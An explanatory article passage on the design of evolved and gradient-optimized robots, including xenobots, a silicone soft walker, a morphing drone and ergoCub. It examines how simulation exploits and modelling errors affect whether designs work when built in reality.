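- More than half of the body had to be passive, which left room for other kinds of cell and reduced the energy the organism used.

To build the chosen design, the biologists placed heart tissue between two layers of embryonic skin tissue and let them heal together for an hour. They then carved the result into shape with forceps and a hot wire 13 micrometres thick.

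### Exploits the robustness filter would miss

The timing test removes physics exploits that need precise coordination. Suppose a simulated body gains free energy only when two of its parts contract within a hundredth of a second of each other, and the design has evolved to do this. After the random shifts, only about one copy in 20 still meets the condition. If the design covers 10 body lengths when the exploit works and 1 when it fails, its average over 20 copies is about 1.5. An ordinary crawler that covers 2 body lengths in every copy ranks higher.

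An exploit with a high enough score would still survive, because the filter uses the average. If the lucky copy covered 100 body lengths, the average would be about 6. Ranking designs by their lowest score, as Fontijne did in some of his runs, would remove that exploit.

The filter also can't detect exploits that work regardless of timing. In a body with a single contractile voxel, for example, shifting the timing only starts the same movement earlier or later. A clump of cubes that vibrated across the floor like Cheney's could pass the filter.

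The test also does not expose errors shared by all 20 copies, such as the friction error in the silicone robots. The xenobot simulation had a known error of this kind. Its muscle voxels swelled as well as shrank because swelling produced faster designs, although heart tissue can only contract. Kriegman writes that this did not need to be corrected for the behaviour to transfer.

Designs that exploit measurement loopholes can be just as robust. When the team scored designs by how far they carried an object, some dragged it along the ground instead, and small changes in timing would not necessarily stop them. The team closed the loophole by requiring tissue to surround the object completely.

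### Turning xenobots upside down

The team built six xenobots from one design and filmed them in 27 ten-minute sessions. They also simulated the design 25 times, varying the muscle timing each time, and compared the directions of travel.

They divided the possible directions into four: forward, backward, left and right. All six organisms moved in the predicted direction, but one hardly moved at all, so the team counted only five as successes. If each organism had picked a direction at random, the probability of at least five matches would be

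6 × (1/4)⁵ × (3/4) + (1/4)⁶ ≈ 0.005.

This is good evidence that the design determined the direction, although it comes from a single design. The team did not test whether the xenobots travelled as far as the simulation predicted.

Next they turned the organisms upside down. Both the simulated design and the real organisms travelled a much shorter distance this way. The University of Vermont's *Team builds first living robots* compares them to beetles stuck on their backs. One of the six real organisms still moved forward, probably because its muscle was closer to its upper side than in the others.

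The reported probability of such a drop occurring by chance, below 0.0001, overstates the evidence. The calculation treats repeated runs of the same organism as independent, and it reuses a single upside-down run several times for two of the organisms. If each organism counted only once, even a drop in all six would have a 1/64 probability of occurring by chance, or about 0.016. The team did count each organism only once in the direction test.

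### How much of the movement comes from the design

The clearest doubt about the xenobots comes from the team's own early experiments. Those organisms had no muscle, but they were propelled by cilia, tiny beating hairs that grew on their skin. Kriegman reports that all of them moved, in unpredictable directions and at unpredictable speeds. He warns that comparing them with simulations could therefore have produced false positives, because a body with cilia moves whether or not its design is good.

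Frog skin cells left together form a ball that is covered in cilia and swims, though no one designed its shape. *Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells* describes human cells that assemble themselves into moving bodies. When the building material is alive, then, movement alone is weak evidence for an evolved design.

The team addressed this by suppressing the cilia in the organisms used for the transfer test, so that only muscle could move them. The upside-down test also helps rule out a current in the dish or a few remaining cilia as the cause of movement, because either would probably have moved an organism whichever way up it was.

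The simulation gave the muscle voxels random timing, but the real heart cells synchronised their contractions spontaneously. Kriegman and colleagues say this helped the organisms move.

The organisms also differed from the design in shape. The team compared images of a xenobot with the simulated body and measured the greatest distance in each image between any piece of tissue and the nearest matching tissue. This distance averaged 323 micrometres, or 38 per cent of the organism's largest diameter, though most of the tissue was closer to its intended place. The builders had made that xenobot by a slow, more precise method of placing cells, but for the movement tests they used a less precise method that was about ten times faster.

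The experiments don't show whether evolution improved the body. A roughly carved lump with muscle near its underside might also crawl, and stop when turned over. To find out, the team would have needed to build unevolved bodies with the same amount of muscle and compare how far they and the evolved ones moved.

### Matthews's soft walker

In *Efficient automatic design of robots* (2023), Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues built an unoptimized body for comparison. They started with a simulated soft rectangle containing 64 holes and 64 patches of muscle, all placed randomly. A differentiable simulator then calculated how to move or resize each hole, and move each muscle, to make the robot faster.

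If a hole had a sharp edge, moving it slightly would often leave the same simulated particles inside it, and the computed slope would be zero. The team therefore made the material thin out gradually towards the centre of each hole. A particle at a fraction d of the hole's radius from the centre kept d² of its normal mass, so one halfway to the edge kept a quarter. The program deleted particles left with less than a tenth of their normal mass.

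Nine revisions, which took less than 30 seconds on a laptop, raised the robot's speed from almost nothing to 0.5 body lengths per second. Another 99 random starts gave similar results, with an average of 0.45 over all 100. The holes tended to merge into gaps that separated the body into legs.

Kriegman's thesis describes a less successful attempt to design xenobots using gradients. That search estimated the gradient by testing many designs, whereas the differentiable simulator calculated it directly. The search produced a slower xenobot than evolution did, and the design failed all three building requirements.

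Matthews and colleagues cast their first optimized walker in silicone at a quarter of its simulated size and drove its muscles with compressed air. They also built the random body that the optimization had started from. In six runs of the walker and five of the random body, the walker went significantly further, while the random body barely moved. This comparison, which the xenobot experiment lacked, shows that the optimization produced a better physical robot.

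The walker's simulated muscles completed about six cycles a second, but the real ones completed only two. The simulated robot moved about 0.085 body lengths per cycle. If the real one matched that stride perfectly, it would move at 0.17 body lengths per second, a third of the simulated speed. For a robot 5 centimetres wide, that is less than a centimetre per second.

The silicone body also differed from the simulated one, because silicone cannot thin out gradually as the simulated material did. The builders made the real holes about 40 per cent as wide as the simulated ones and filled the thinned regions around them with solid silicone. They covered the floor with cornstarch to match the simulator's friction and placed rails beside the robot because its gait curved, though it could walk without them.

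A gradient search also depends heavily on its starting point. *Efficient automatic design of robots* acknowledges that its method is unlikely to find the best possible design. *Evolution and learning in differentiable robots* (2024) criticises earlier gradient methods for simply following the slope near a random starting body. Its own method evolves the bodies and uses gradients to train each one. Each simulated generation contained 10,000 new robots.

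### Robots built since 2024

Evolved and optimized robots are still rarely built in the real world. *Evolution and learning in differentiable robots* notes that, after three decades of research, surprisingly few designs have been tried even in simulation.

*Text2Robot* (2024) describes walking robots evolved from written descriptions. The team built four of them, each in about a day, and made the motors repeat the joint positions recorded in simulation. The target speed was 0.1 metres per second, and the team judged the robots' walking speed sufficient. Like the Golem robots, they could not react if a foot slipped.

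A more precise comparison comes from a drone. *Task-Driven Closed-Loop Design Optimization of Passively Morphing Quadrotors* (2026) describes a four-rotor aircraft that changes shape as it pushes through a narrow gap. Its designers optimized it in simulation, then compared 50 simulated flights through a 20-centimetre gap with 50 real ones. They measured how sharply the drone turned and tilted just after it came through:

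| | Simulation used for the design | Simulation corrected afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Error in maximum turning speed | 15% | 6% |
| Error in maximum tilt | 42% | 4% |

The original simulation underestimated both. With a 42 per cent error, for example, it would predict a tilt of 5.8 degrees for a real drone that tilted by 10. The real drone was 20 per cent heavier than the simulated one, and its motors responded about 14 milliseconds late. Correcting the mass, its distribution and the motor response removed most of the error. The optimized design still passed through the gap, and its designers suggest that a more accurate simulation might have produced a better design.

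However, they obtained the corrections by measuring the finished drone, so these could not have guided the original design. *Towards Shared Embodied Intelligence in Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes the same problem with ergoCub, a humanoid robot whose designers optimized its body before building it. The optimization used simple shapes of uniform density, while the real robot had wiring, covers and reused parts. The team proposes repeating the optimization as the mechanical design becomes more detailed, so that later rounds use more realistic shapes and masses.

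That would reduce errors in modelling the body, but not necessarily in modelling its contact with the world. *Toward Physical Recursive Self-Improvement* (2025), a position paper on designing humanoids, warns that a more faithful simulator alone cannot guarantee that behaviour that depends on the body will be correct.

*Generating Freeform Endoskeletal Robots* (2024) suggests relying on variety instead. Its robots exist only in simulation. They have soft bodies around jointed skeletons, and a single controller can operate many different bodies. The team argues that a large population achieves the same behaviour in many ways, so one is more likely to work in reality. This is plausible when designs fail for different reasons, but variety helps less when they all depend on the same error, as did the two best silicone robots, which both crawled backwards.
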